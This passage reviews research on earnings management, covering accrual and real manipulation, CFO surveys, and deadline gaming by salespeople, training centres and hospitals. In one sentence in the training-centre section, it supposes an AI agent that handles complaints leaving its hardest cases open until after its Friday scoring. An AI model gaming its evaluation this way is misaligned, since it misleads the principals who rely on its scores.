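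Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management? The Shapes of the Frequency Distributions of Earnings Metrics*, argued that researchers' own methods may have created the gap. One possible cause is dividing profit by share price. Suppose one company loses 4 cents a share and another earns 4 cents, but the loss-making company's shares trade at $5 and the profitable company's at $10. The loss becomes −0.8% of the share price and the profit becomes 0.4%. If the intervals are 0.5% wide, the profit falls in the interval just above zero, but the loss falls outside the interval just below zero. Sample requirements, such as coverage by financial analysts, may also exclude more losses than profits. They concluded that the shape of the distribution isn't by itself evidence of earnings management.

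In *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) replied that Durtschi and Easton had shown only that some research designs make the gap disappear. One of those designs left profit in dollars and used intervals $100,000 wide. That width is about 1.3% of the market value of a typical company in the smallest quarter of the sample, but 0.005% for one in the largest quarter. A large company can often shift its reported profit by much more than $100,000, so the companies that crossed zero would come from many intervals, not just the one immediately below zero.

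When Burgstahler and Chuk adjusted the bin width for company size, from $20,000 for the smallest companies to $2.5 million for the largest, clear gaps appeared in the upper three quarters of companies by size. The result for the smallest companies was inconclusive because their distribution peaks just above zero anyway. They also found an excess of companies at nine of the ten multiples of 10 cents in earnings per share up to a dollar. Differences in how investors value profits and losses can't explain an excess at 70 or 80 cents.

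Other work also suggests that scaling doesn't account for the whole gap. *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling* used matched pairs of companies to deal with sample selection, and *An alternative approach to detect earnings management* (2023) reached the same conclusion with a new technique.

If managers turn small losses into small profits by manipulating accruals, companies with small profits should have higher abnormal accruals than companies with small losses. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna found that both groups had high abnormal accruals, in similar proportions. When they kept only companies whose abnormal accruals lowered profit, the gap between the number of small profits and the number of small losses didn't shrink. Either the regression used to estimate abnormal accruals missed the manipulation, or something else produced the gap. They suggest several possibilities,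 including stock exchange rules that favour profitable companies and accounting rules that discourage the recording of small losses. Managers might also have changed the business itself.

### Abnormal cash flow, production costs and spending

Roychowdhury tested for changes to the business by estimating normal levels of three quantities. With S for this year's sales, S₋₁ for last year's and ΔS₋₁ for last year's change in sales, the regressions are

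- cash flow/A = a₀ + a₁(1/A) + b₁(S/A) + b₂(ΔS/A) + e
- production costs/A = a₀ + a₁(1/A) + b₁(S/A) + b₂(ΔS/A) + b₃(ΔS₋₁/A) + e
- discretionary spending/A = a₀ + a₁(1/A) + b(S₋₁/A) + e

Cash flow here means cash from operations. Discretionary spending covers advertising, research and development, and selling and administrative costs, which often include training and maintenance. As in the Jones model, the residual e is the abnormal part.

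Production costs are the cost of goods sold plus the change in stock, and they reveal overproduction that the cost of goods sold would hide. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of 100, pays 2 for the materials in each unit and sells 100 units. If it makes 100 units, the cost of goods sold is 300. If it makes 125, the fixed costs are spread over more units, and the cost of goods sold falls to 280. Reported profit rises by 20, but production costs rise from 300 to 350, and 25 units are left unsold.

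For a worked example of abnormal spending, take a company that starts the year with assets of $200 million after sales of $250 million the year before. Using Roychowdhury's average estimates, its normal discretionary spending is

0.1524 + 2.7480/200 + 0.1596 × 250/200 = 0.3656

of assets, or $73.1 million. If it actually spends $62 million, or 31% of assets, the residual is about −0.056, a shortfall of $11.1 million. (In an actual test the estimates would come from the company's own industry and year.)

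The formula uses last year's sales to avoid a false alarm. If the company pulled $25 million of sales into this year, a formula with this year's sales and the same coefficient would raise the estimate of normal spending by about $4 million. The company would appear to have cut spending by that amount even if it had made no cuts.

Roychowdhury's suspects were 503 company-years between 1987 and 2001 with profits of at least zero but below 0.5% of assets. The table shows the difference between them and two comparison groups, in percentage points of assets, after adjusting for size, profit and market valuation.

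| Abnormal amount | Compared with all others | Compared with companies within 7.5% of zero profit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| Discretionary spending | −5.9 | −1.8 |
| Production costs | +5.0 | +2.8 |

All six differences are statistically significant, but the shortfall in spending is less than a third as large when the companies are compared with others of similar profitability. Roychowdhury points out that this comparison group probably contains more manipulators, which would make the difference look smaller than it is. The fall in cash flow is also hard to interpret, because manipulation could lower cash flow through discounts and overproduction or raise it through spending cuts.

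The evidence on production costs is the strongest. Abnormal production costs were higher among companies with profits just above zero than in any neighboring interval, including those with losses. If a slump had caused the high costs, they should have been at least as high among companies that lost money. The effect was also larger in manufacturing, where companies can overproduce. The pattern in spending was less distinctive, because spending was also significantly low in two intervals below zero.

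Later critics have argued that the tests can mistake business strategy for manipulation. A company that sells cheap unbranded goods has high production costs relative to its sales and spends little on advertising. If the rest of its industry sells expensive brands, the company will look like a manipulator every year. Across Roychowdhury's whole sample, abnormal production costs and abnormal spending had a correlation of −0.63. Roychowdhury attributes this to managers who overproduce and cut spending at the same time. But most of these companies weren't near the zero target, and differences in strategy would produce the same correlation. A researcher who relates the residuals to something else that varies with strategy, such as debt or executive pay, may find a link that has nothing to do with manipulation.

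### Looking for the payback

Boundary shifting should leave a trace in the following period. Accruals that managers bring forward must reverse, so a company that inflated them in one year should have unusually low accruals in the next. A simple reversal test estimates

abnormal accruals = a + b(suspect year) + c(year after) + e,

where the terms in brackets are 1 in the year named and 0 otherwise. Manipulation should make b positive and c negative, so the researcher tests the difference b − c. If managers add 20 in December and the whole amount reverses the next year, b is 20, c is −20 and the difference is 40. The effect is then twice as large. If the random variation in the two years is independent, it grows by only about 41%.

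Subtracting also removes any influence that raises accruals equally in both years, as steady growth might. Dechow, Hutton and colleagues found in *Detecting Earnings Management: A New Approach* (2012) that including reversals increased the power of the tests by around 40%. Researchers get that benefit only if they know roughly when the reversal will come.

The test works best when a manager shifts outcomes once and then stops. A manager who shifts them every year can hide the reversal. The company in the Stein example reports the same figure every year, so its accounts contain no unusual year followed by a reversal.

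Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, use the later reversal of the gain to separate the two kinds of manipulation. In their example, a company normally has sales of 100, expenses of 60 and a profit of 40. Sales drop to 90 for one year, and the manager wants to keep profit at 40.

| What the manager does | Profit in the bad year | Profit the next year | Total | Where the payback appears |
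|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 40 | 70 | – |
| Understates bad debts by 10 | 40 | 30 | 70 | Higher accrual expenses |
| Cuts advertising by 10 | 40 | 25 | 65 | Lower cash sales |

Their model assumes that a spending cut of R reduces the next period's sales by R(1 + gR), where g measures how damaging cuts are. If g is 0.05, a cut of 10 reduces sales by 15. The loss exceeds the saving because the model assumes that the company was already spending the right amount.

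To apply this to real accounts, Gerakos and colleagues run the regression

Δprofit = a + b(profit) + c(suspect) + d(profit × suspect) + e,

where Δprofit is the change from this period to the next. If d is negative, the profits of suspect companies fade faster than those of the comparison group. They repeat the regression with the changes in sales, expenses, cash earnings and accrual earnings to find where the fading occurs. They then work out which mixture of accrual and real manipulation would produce the same results.

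Gerakos and colleagues' annual suspects were 3,268 company-years with a small rise in profit but no rise in sales. The comparison group was 19,597 company-years with a small rise in profit and growing sales. For profit, d was −0.138 (standard error 0.015), so for each extra dollar of profit, the next year's change was about 14 cents lower among suspects. Cash earnings accounted for 8 cents of this and accrual earnings for 6, and both differences were significant. They conclude that managers used both kinds of manipulation.

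The mix of accrual and real earnings management is uncertain. The paper's introduction puts it at 65% accrual and 35% real, but in the results, the combinations that fit use 30% accrual and 70% real, and the best fit has 45% accrual. The paper also describes the difference in future expenses as significant, but the estimate is 0.067 with a standard error of 0.054, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

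The two annual groups also differ in their largest losses. The worst 1% of suspects lost at least 35% of their assets in the year, against 11% in the comparison group. Very large losses often shrink the following year, which would also make d negative. Some of the apparent payback may therefore be recovery by companies in trouble.

In the quarterly comparison, the suspects met analysts' fourth-quarter forecasts exactly or beat them by a cent per share, while the comparison group missed by one or two cents. Profits again faded faster among suspects (d = −0.089), but this time the difference came through accruals, and the best fit was almost entirely accrual manipulation. Gerakos and colleagues think this makes sense because a manager has little time to change the business in the last weeks of a quarter.

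That conclusion may not extend to early shipments. The model assumes that all manipulation happens through expenses, so it can't represent an order moved from January to December. If the customer buys on credit, the early sale raises the amount owed in December and leaves less owed later. The reversal would then appear partly in accruals, even though the manager had changed the shipping date. The lack of a clear reversal in sales does suggest that early shipments weren't common enough to dominate the sample.

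The estimated adjustments also seem large. In the quarterly data, the best fit gives them a standard deviation of 1.2% of assets, twice the suspects' average quarterly profit of 0.6%. The accounting scholar Ray Ball raised a similar objection to the whole field in 2013. According to Gerakos and colleagues, he argued that researchers' estimates imply implausibly large manipulation, and doubted that they could find with public data what auditors with far better information had missed.

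### Switching after Sarbanes-Oxley

The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and increased the penalties for false ones. Both changes made accrual manipulation riskier. Managers were still free to cut advertising, so they might do more of that instead.

In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that their measure of accrual manipulation rose from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, then fell significantly. Real activities manipulation had been declining before the act and rose afterwards. After the act, companies that only just reached a profit target also relied less on accruals and more on real activities than similar companies had before it.

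The law applied across the stock market while the scandals and the end of the technology boom were also changing how companies behaved, so it is hard to tell how much of the switch the law caused. The comparison also depends on the regressions described above, and a change in companies' normal spending over those years could look like a change in manipulation.

Zang (2012), in *Evidence on the Trade-Off Between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, tested whether managers substitute one kind of manipulation for the other by comparing companies that faced different constraints on each. Accrual manipulation is harder when auditors scrutinize the accounts closely or when earlier manipulation has left little room for more. Cutting spending does more harm to a company that is already in poor financial health or a weak competitive position. Zang found that managers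 relied more on whichever kind had fewer drawbacks for them. Managers also adjusted accruals after they knew how much the year's real activities manipulation had raised profit, and they manipulated accruals more when it had raised profit less than expected.

A rule against manipulating accruals can lead managers to make more real changes to the business instead. Suppose a manager must raise profit by 1, with A from accruals and R from real changes, at a personal cost of pA²/2 + qR²/2. The mix that minimizes this cost has pA = qR. If p and q are both 1, the manager gets half from each, at a total cost of 0.25. If a new law doubles p, the manager gets one-third from accruals and two-thirds from real changes, and the total cost rises to about 0.33.

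If reaching the target is worth only 0.25 to the manager, the largest shortfall worth closing falls from 1 to 0.87. To close a shortfall of that size, the manager uses 0.29 of accruals and 0.58 of real changes, so total manipulation falls but real manipulation rises from 0.5 to 0.58. The company can still end up worse off because, as *Real Activities Manipulation and Firm Valuation* points out, cutting useful spending damages later cash flow more than changing an estimate does.

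Burgstahler and Chuk cite Gilliam and colleagues (2013), who found that the gap at zero profit disappeared after Sarbanes-Oxley. Scaling and sample selection hadn't changed in a way that could explain this, which is further evidence against Durtschi and Easton's account. But if managers had replaced accrual manipulation with an equal amount of real manipulation, the gap should have remained, since it reflects total profit. Managers must have become less willing or less able to move profit across zero, or less interested in doing so. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna had already found that the gap at zero was shrinking before the act while the gap at analysts' forecasts was growing, so some managers may have shifted from avoiding losses to meeting forecasts.

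### Why accounts don't reveal intent

Even if all the tests agree, they can't show why a manager cut spending. Suppose a company barely makes a profit, spends less than normal and earns less the next year. Its manager may have cut advertising to avoid a loss, or may have cut it because it wasn't working and then lost a large customer. The moved-boundary test from the first section would distinguish these cases, but the accounts record only what happened with the actual closing date.

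A reversal doesn't prove that a misstatement was deliberate, because honest mistakes reverse too. Managers who underestimate bad debts will report lower profit when customers fail to pay, whether or not they meant to underestimate them.

Targets can also change behaviour without any manipulation. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna suggest that the aim of reporting a profit may help managers motivate employees and set budgets. If employees work harder to avoid a loss, small losses will be scarce and cash flow will improve. In *Management by the Numbers*, Hemmer and Labro (2019) model companies whose managers use unbiased information to make business decisions and report the results truthfully. *An alternative approach to detect earnings management* lists their work among explanations of the gap at zero that don't involve earnings management.

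Researchers can narrow the possibilities by comparing accounts from periods with different incentives. Jones compared years with and without a trade investigation, and Gilliam and colleagues compared years before and after a new law. Such comparisons are better evidence that an incentive affected the figures than a single unusual residual is. But they describe groups of companies, and an incentive can influence a manager who doesn't mean to mislead anyone.

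Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as managers' explanations of their decisions or a company's internal messages. In the Under Armour case, an executive's remark explained the early shipments in a way that sales figures alone could not.

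## Surveys and experiments on managers facing a deadline

Researchers can ask a manager why he or she cut advertising in December, but the answer may not be honest. It helps to compare the answer with cases where otherwise similar people had different deadlines or payment dates, and see whether they behaved differently.

### What finance chiefs would do to reach a target

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly chief financial officers (CFOs), and interviewed another 20. They emailed the questionnaire to 3,174 people, of whom 8.4% replied. Another 134 people filled in a paper copy at a conference in New York in November 2003. Most of the results cover the 312 companies they could identify as public.

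For one question, the executives imagined that the quarter was nearly over and earnings might fall below target. They then rated nine steps that their company "might" take within GAAP, the US accounting rules. The table gives their answers for seven of these steps.

| Step | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance | 80% | 11% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | 55% | 24% |
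| Book revenue now instead of next quarter, if the rules allow either | 40% | 38% |
| Give customers incentives to buy more this quarter | 39% | 41% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | 28% | 51% |
| Postpone an accounting charge | 21% | 63% |
| Change accounting assumptions, for example on pensions | 8% | 78% |

The two most popular steps both count as real activities manipulation if the company takes them only to reach the target. One CFO said the preference exists because auditors can second-guess a company's accounting but can't readily challenge business decisions made in the ordinary course of work.

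The 80% figure is weaker evidence of boundary shifting than the 55%. Cutting an advertising campaign that wasn't working would count towards the 80%, and the question didn't mention any harm to the company. The executives in the 55% accepted that the delay would do some harm, but they agreed only that their company might do this, not that it had.

The figures for accounting steps may be low partly because Graham and colleagues ran the survey a little over a year after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, when few executives would have wanted to admit to adjusting the books. But the preference for operating decisions predates the act. In a 1990 survey by Bruns and Merchant, which Graham and colleagues cite, managers considered it more ethical to manage earnings through operating decisions than through accounting.

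### A good project at the wrong time

Another survey question, closer to an experiment, asked executives to imagine that their company finds a new project near the end of the quarter. The project would return 16%, while the company's capital costs 12%. It is no riskier than the rest of the business, so it is worth taking, but it would reduce this quarter's earnings per share by 10 cents. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90 per share. The executives gave the probability that their company would take the project at each of four starting levels of earnings per share.

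| Earnings without the project | With the project | Average probability of going ahead | Executives certain to go ahead | Executives who put it below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 45% | 13% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 18% | 34% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 17% | 39% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 19% | 45% |

Only the company's position relative to the forecast changes from row to row, so the drop from 80% to 59% is good evidence that the executives would let the target influence an investment decision.

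Graham and colleagues overstate the result a little. They write that most managers would avoid a worthwhile project if it meant missing the forecast, and treat the 59% as a share of respondents. The 59% is an average of the probabilities respondents gave, and only about a third put the chance below half. A fairer summary is that four in five executives weren't certain their company would take a project it clearly should take.

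The last row does not fit the simple model of a threshold bonus. In that model, a manager who is bound to miss the target does best by taking costs now, because that makes the next target easier to reach. Executives at a company 50 cents short of the forecast should then be willing to start the project. But the average probability of starting it was lowest in that row, and only 12% of the executives were more willing to go ahead at $1.40 than at $1.80.

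The managers' stated motives may explain this. About 86% agreed that reaching earnings benchmarks builds credibility with investors, and 82% that it helps the share price, but only 40% agreed that it helps employees earn bonuses. If investors punish every missing cent, a company that is already short of its benchmark still has a reason to avoid falling another 10 cents short.

The executives also described something close to the trap in Stein's model, where investors expect inflated figures and punish a manager who stops inflating them. They thought investors assume most companies can "find the money" to reach a target, so a company that misses by a cent or two appears to have hidden problems.

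Private ownership doesn't seem to reduce this behavior much. Among the 46 private companies in the survey, 86% of executives said they might cut discretionary spending and 59% said they might delay a project. Neither figure differs significantly from the one for public companies, although the private sample is small. This fits poorly with the Under Armour executive's remark that a privately held company wouldn't have shipped the goods in December. Private companies may have other targets to meet. About 70% of their executives agreed that reaching benchmarks helps them avoid breaching the terms of loans, compared with 27% at public companies.

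In the interviews, 18 of the 20 CFOs acknowledged a trade-off between this quarter's earnings and the best long-run decision. Fifteen thought every company would or should take steps to deliver earnings, provided the steps were legal and the sacrifice wasn't too large. Their examples included persuading customers to order more before the quarter ended, and announcing a price rise for January so customers would buy in December.

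Graham and colleagues also asked why managers would shift outcomes when the effect reverses later. Most of the CFOs hoped growth would cover the reversal, but they admitted that small adjustments could build up into a large write-off if business kept getting worse. A manager who expects growth can therefore shift outcomes in good faith and still end up with a serious problem.

Graham and colleagues suggest that their figures may be a lower bound, since people don't like to admit to destroying value. That is plausible for the project question, but less clear for a question about what a company "might" do, which an executive can answer yes to without ever having faced the choice. Nine in ten of the people they approached didn't answer, and there is no way to know how they would have replied.

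### How common it is

For *Earnings quality* (2013), Dichev, Graham and colleagues surveyed 169 CFOs of public companies and interviewed 12 CFOs and two people who set accounting standards. The CFOs believed that about 20% of companies manage their earnings in any given period. *The Misrepresentation of Earnings* (2016), an expanded version of that paper with answers from nearly 400 CFOs, puts the typical distortion at 10% of reported earnings.

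Those are estimates about other companies. CFOs know how the work gets done, but they don't see most companies' books, and a few memorable cases could easily inflate their guesses.

If the 10% estimate is about right, the tests in the previous section will miss most cases. A company with assets of $1 billion and a reported profit of $50 million would be overstating profit by $5 million, or 0.5% of assets. Accrual models have trouble detecting even overstatements of 1% or 2% of assets at a single company. The 10% estimate also lends some support to Ray Ball's complaint that researchers' estimates of manipulation are implausibly large.

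Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg (2025), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Earnings Manipulations*, asked nearly a thousand executives about their own companies' actual conduct. The executives came from the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 large and small US companies. The journal had agreed to publish the study if the researchers followed their planned procedures, according to Gies Business (2025), the business school at the University of Illinois. Publication therefore did not depend on a striking result.

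In the direct survey, nearly 27% of executives said that their company had manipulated earnings in some way between 2018 and 2023. Herbold (2025), in *Gauging the True Rate of Corporate Earnings Manipulation*, gives the separate rates:

- 18% reported real activities manipulation, which the survey defined as changing an operation to meet a near-term target at the expense of long-term value.
- 8.8% reported making bad news harder to find or understand in the company's disclosures.
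- 6.6% reported accrual manipulation within the rules.
- 3.9% reported withholding information that could put off investors.
- Nobody reported fraud.

Other executives took part in a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements they agree with, so they can admit to something without anyone knowing that they did. Suppose one group sees four harmless statements and agrees with 2.0 of them on average. A second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, and agrees with 2.3. If people were assigned to the groups at random, the difference suggests that about 30% of them agree with the sensitive statement.

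The list experiment estimated real activities manipulation at 29.9%, compared with 18% in the direct survey, and fraud at 12.4%, compared with zero. Executives evidently didn't admit everything when asked directly. But list experiments are noisy because the harmless statements add variation. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the estimate would have a standard error of 10 percentage points, so an estimate of 30% would be clearly above zero but one of 12% would not.

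The surveys agree less well than their headline figures suggest. Dichev and colleagues' 20% is the share of companies manipulating earnings in any one period, while Cade and colleagues' 27% is the share over five years. If a different random 20% of companies manipulated earnings each year, about 67% would do so at least once in five years. The two figures are compatible only if mostly the same companies do it year after year, the CFOs overestimated the problem, or many executives in the direct survey didn't admit to it.

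The share of executives who might delay a project, 55%, is also much higher than the 18% or 30% whose companies sacrificed long-term value in some way. Many executives who would shift outcomes to reach a target may not have needed to in those five years. In all the surveys that separate the two methods, real changes to the business appear more common than accounting changes among those who did manipulate earnings.

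### Limits and audits in the laboratory

A survey can't show what would happen if the rules were different. *Financial Reporting Regulation in the Laboratory*, published in *Management Science*, reports a controlled experiment on two kinds of regulation: a tight or weak limit on earnings management, and the possibility of an audit. The researchers measured how informative the reported earnings were and how closely prices followed the companies' real value.

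A tight limit improved both, and so did the possibility of an audit. A weak limit made both worse.

The limit on how much managers can inflate their reports can affect whether an honest report is convincing. Suppose a company is worth either 50 or 60, and buyers see only what its manager reports. If managers can add at most 5, the manager of a company worth 50 can't report more than 55, so an honest report of 60 is convincing. If managers can add up to 15, the manager of a company worth 50 can report 65. The manager of a company worth 60 then has to inflate the figure to more than 65 to stand out, even though the company really is worth more.

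Economists call this kind of inflation a costly signal. In the experiment, limits led to too much spending on such signals, while audits suppressed the manipulation itself and so did more for overall welfare.

Experimenters control the rules in a laboratory, so differences in strategy or growth between real companies can't explain the result. But the experiment is about reports and prices, so it doesn't show what a manager with a real factory would do under a tight limit. The evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that some would skip maintenance instead.

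### Sales at the end of the year

The best evidence from real organisations on the effect of deadlines comes from comparing organisations whose evaluation periods end at different times. *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (Oyer, 1998) uses the fact that companies close their books in different months. Suppose two makers of garden furniture sell to the same shops, but one ends its year in June and the other in December. If only the first has an unusually good June and a poor July, the summer season can't be the reason.

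Oyer found that manufacturers sold more at the end of their financial year, and less at the start of the next, than seasonal patterns would explain. He attributed this to pay schemes that reward salespeople and executives for reaching annual targets, which lead them to cut prices, vary their effort over the year and influence when customers buy.

However, a company may have chosen to end its fiscal year just after its busy season, which would also produce a strong last quarter and a weak first one. Some of the late sales may also be extra business that salespeople won by working harder. Only the sales that would otherwise have come in the new year count as boundary shifting.

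In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) studied one large seller of business software. Its salespeople earned a higher commission rate the more they sold in a quarter, and the count reset each quarter. They all faced the same deadline, but their incentive to close a deal before it depended on how much they had already sold that quarter.

Suppose the commission is 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15% on anything above that. A salesperson who has already sold $1 million is negotiating a $500,000 deal, which the customer would also sign next month, after the quarter ends. Closing it now earns the salesperson $75,000. Closing it next quarter earns $25,000 if it is the only deal that quarter. The salesperson could offer a 20% discount to close the deal now and still earn $60,000, but the company would lose $100,000 of revenue and pay $35,000 more in commission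 than if it had waited.

Larkin found that salespeople timed deals to increase their commissions. They agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close the deal, and Larkin estimates that this mispricing cost the company 6–8% of revenue. Their commission rate rose as they sold more, which may also have made them work harder and so offset some of that cost.

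This fits the earlier model of unequal rates. A higher rate on one side of the date was enough, without anyone having to fall just short of a target.

### Choosing when to count a trainee

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied training centres in a US government programme for people who had trouble finding work. The centres' awards depended partly on how many trainees had jobs when they officially left the programme. The centres could choose that date, within limits, even after the training had finished.

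The centres had reason to record trainees with jobs straight away and to delay recording unemployed ones in case they found work. At the end of the programme year, the centres could also choose which year an unemployed trainee counted towards. Suppose a centre needs 60% of its leavers to have jobs, and 55 of the 100 people who have finished training do. If it waits until the next programme year to record nine of the unemployed, its rate for this year becomes 55 out of 91, or just over 60%.

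Courty and Marschke found that centres timed their reports in this way to increase their awards, and concluded that the gaming made the training less efficient. This harm came from what appears to be the equivalent of accrual manipulation, since recording someone in July instead of June doesn't change whether they have a job.

An AI agent that answers customer complaints could do the same by leaving its hardest cases open until after it is scored on Friday. A principal can prevent this fairly easily by scoring each case a set time after it arrives, such as 30 days, so that the agent can't choose when the case counts.

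### Hospital stays that end just after a payment

Long-term care hospitals face a separate payment threshold for each patient. They treat people who need weeks of care, and Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, pays for many of them. Medicare pays relatively little for a short stay. Once the stay reaches a set number of days, the payment jumps to a large lump sum, and after that the hospital usually earns nothing more for keeping the patient.

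Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2018), in *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs*, put the payment jump at about $13,500 and found that discharges rose substantially just after the threshold. The patients discharged then because of the payment were relatively healthy, which suggests that hospitals had been keeping patients who could have gone home or to cheaper care.

*Strategic Patient Discharge* (Eliason, Grieco and colleagues, 2018) found the same pattern, which was stronger at for-profit hospitals and at those that a leading chain had acquired.

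The threshold differs between diagnoses, and the rise in discharges shifts with it. The rise did not occur before Medicare introduced this payment system in the early 2000s. Patients don't recover on an insurer's schedule, so it is hard to think of an explanation other than the payment. Of all the studies of people, this one comes closest to the moved-boundary test from the first section.

Einav and colleagues found no compelling evidence of an effect on patients' deaths. The clearest loss was Medicare's. They estimate that a different payment schedule could save it about $2,100 per admission, or 5% of what it pays, without leaving the hospitals worse off. The estimate comes from a model of how hospitals decide on discharges, because Medicare hadn't tried the schedule.

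### Reporting more often, or less

The studies so far compare behaviour on either side of a boundary between evaluation windows. Changing the length of the window could have different effects, because shorter windows make boundaries more frequent and leave less time for an investment to pay off before the next one.

American companies went from annual to half-yearly to quarterly reporting between 1950 and 1970. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017) used this change to estimate how shorter reporting periods affect investment. With a difference-in-differences design, they compared the change in investment at companies that began reporting more often with the change over the same years at companies that didn't. A boom or a recession should affect both groups, so subtracting one change from the other removes most of its influence.

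Companies that had to report more often cut their annual investment by about 1.5–1.9% of total assets, according to Accounting Today's *Researchers find quarterly reporting leads to corporate myopia*. For a company with assets of $1 billion, that is $15–19 million a year. Kraft and colleagues found that operating efficiency and sales growth later declined, CPA Practice Advisor reports, which suggests the companies were cutting more than waste.

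This is fairly strong evidence that shorter reporting periods reduced investment in the mid-twentieth century, but weaker evidence about what would happen if companies went back to longer ones now. Analysts' quarterly forecasts, which the CFOs in Graham and colleagues' survey worried about so much, might continue even if companies no longer had to report quarterly.

Britain began to require quarterly reporting in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Roughly 91% of companies still reported quarterly through the end of 2015, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less frequent reporting. By 2017, about 40% of the hundred largest listed companies had moved to half-yearly reports.

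Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017), in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, found no significant effect on British companies' investment from either change. That doesn't necessarily contradict the American result. The British rule let companies publish a short description of their business instead of full quarterly accounts, so it put less pressure on the quarter's profit figure. When the rule ended, most companies kept reporting quarterly, so their evaluation window hardly changed.

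### When the chief executive's shares vest

A manager may also care about dates unrelated to the accounts, such as vesting dates. Companies pay chief executives partly in shares and options that the executive can sell or use only once they vest, on dates fixed years earlier. An executive who expects to sell soon has a reason to want a high share price now. In Stein's model, such an executive corresponds to a manager who sells a larger fraction of their shares at the current price.

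Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, compared quarters when a lot of the chief executive's equity vested with quarters when little did. When more equity was vesting, spending on research and development and on equipment grew more slowly, companies were more likely to issue positive earnings guidance, and analysts raised their forecasts.

Boards had set the vesting dates several years earlier, so a sudden shortage of good projects is unlikely to explain the pattern. But the dates can't be treated as random, because a board might have timed a grant to vest when it expected a large research programme to end.

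All of these companies reported quarterly throughout, so the length of the reporting period can't explain the differences between quarters. A longer reporting period might therefore not change this kind of short-termism, since the executive's own window would still end on the vesting date. The next section discusses deferred pay, which moves that date.

### The American proposal for half-yearly reports

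The United States may soon provide another test. The SEC has required quarterly filings since 1970, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC proposes semiannual reporting option for public companies*, and in May 2026 the agency proposed making them optional. Under the SEC's *Proposal to Allow Optional Semiannual Reporting*, a company could tick a box on its annual report to file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones. The half-yearly report would contain the same kinds of information, and an auditor would still review it.

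The comment period on the SEC's half-yearly reporting proposal ended on 6 July 2026, according to XBRL US (2026). The campaign group Keep It Quarterly, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), counts more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed. In late November the rule was still a proposal, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of Wharton professors thought it overstated the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understated the harms.

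The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, defends the change mainly as giving companies more flexibility. Whether it would also make managers more patient depends on which period ends it removes. A company whose year ends in December would no longer have to close its accounts for investors in March and September, but still would in June and December. The parts maker who skips a repair in December, and faces the consequences by March, would still have as much reason to skip it.

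How much a longer window helps also depends on how long an investment takes to pay off. Suppose a repair pays for itself all at once, two months later. With quarterly reports, the saving comes after the current window whenever the need for the repair arises in the last two months of a quarter, or two-thirds of the time. With half-yearly reports, that happens one-third of the time. If the repair takes a year to pay off, the saving always comes after the current window with either schedule. So half-yearly reporting would help most with short delays and would do little for research that takes a decade.

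The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (CCMR, 2026) argues that any short-termism probably comes from a complex interaction of market forces, which less frequent reports may not change. Marcie Frost, who runs the Californian public pension fund CalPERS, blames quarterly earnings forecasts more specifically. In a passage quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Comment letter on the proposed semiannual reporting rule* (2026), she urges the SEC to discourage companies from issuing these targets instead of changing the reporting dates.

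Graham and colleagues' survey gives this idea some support. Among companies that gave analysts a lot of guidance, the average probability of taking the worthwhile project fell from 79% to 56% when the project would make the company miss the forecast. Among those that gave little, it fell from 81% to 64%. Companies that give guidance may already care more about forecasts. But even if guidance explains the whole difference between the two groups, most of the fall would remain without it, because analysts make forecasts whether or not the company guides them.

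## Deferred pay and clawbacks

If the parts maker pays its bonus for the December quarter in January, the manager has the money before the skipped repair does much damage. The company can pay later, or it can pay in January and keep the right to take the money back.

### Ways of paying later

The simplest way to defer pay is a holdback. A company might award a bonus of 100, pay 40 at once, and pay the other 60 in three years if nothing has gone wrong by then. Long vesting does much the same with shares. An executive who can't sell for five years loses money if the price falls in that time, and nobody at the company has to decide to cut the award.

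A bonus bank is an account in the manager's name. Each year the company adds the manager's bonus, or subtracts it if it is negative, and pays out a fixed fraction of the balance. Suppose the bonus is 10% of profit, and the company earns 300 one year and loses 150 the next. An ordinary plan pays 30 and then nothing, since few managers would accept a bill for a bad year. A bank that pays out a third of its balance each year pays 10 in the first year and keeps 20. The loss then reduces the balance to 5, so the manager gets about 1.7 in the second year and has about 3.3 left in the account.

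The bank also removes a reason to shift profit. Under the ordinary plan, moving 50 of profit from the bad year to the good one raises the first bonus by 5 and costs the manager nothing later, because the second bonus is zero anyway. With the bank, the manager loses the same 5 a year later. But if the balance falls below zero, the manager can resign without repaying the debt.

### How long to wait

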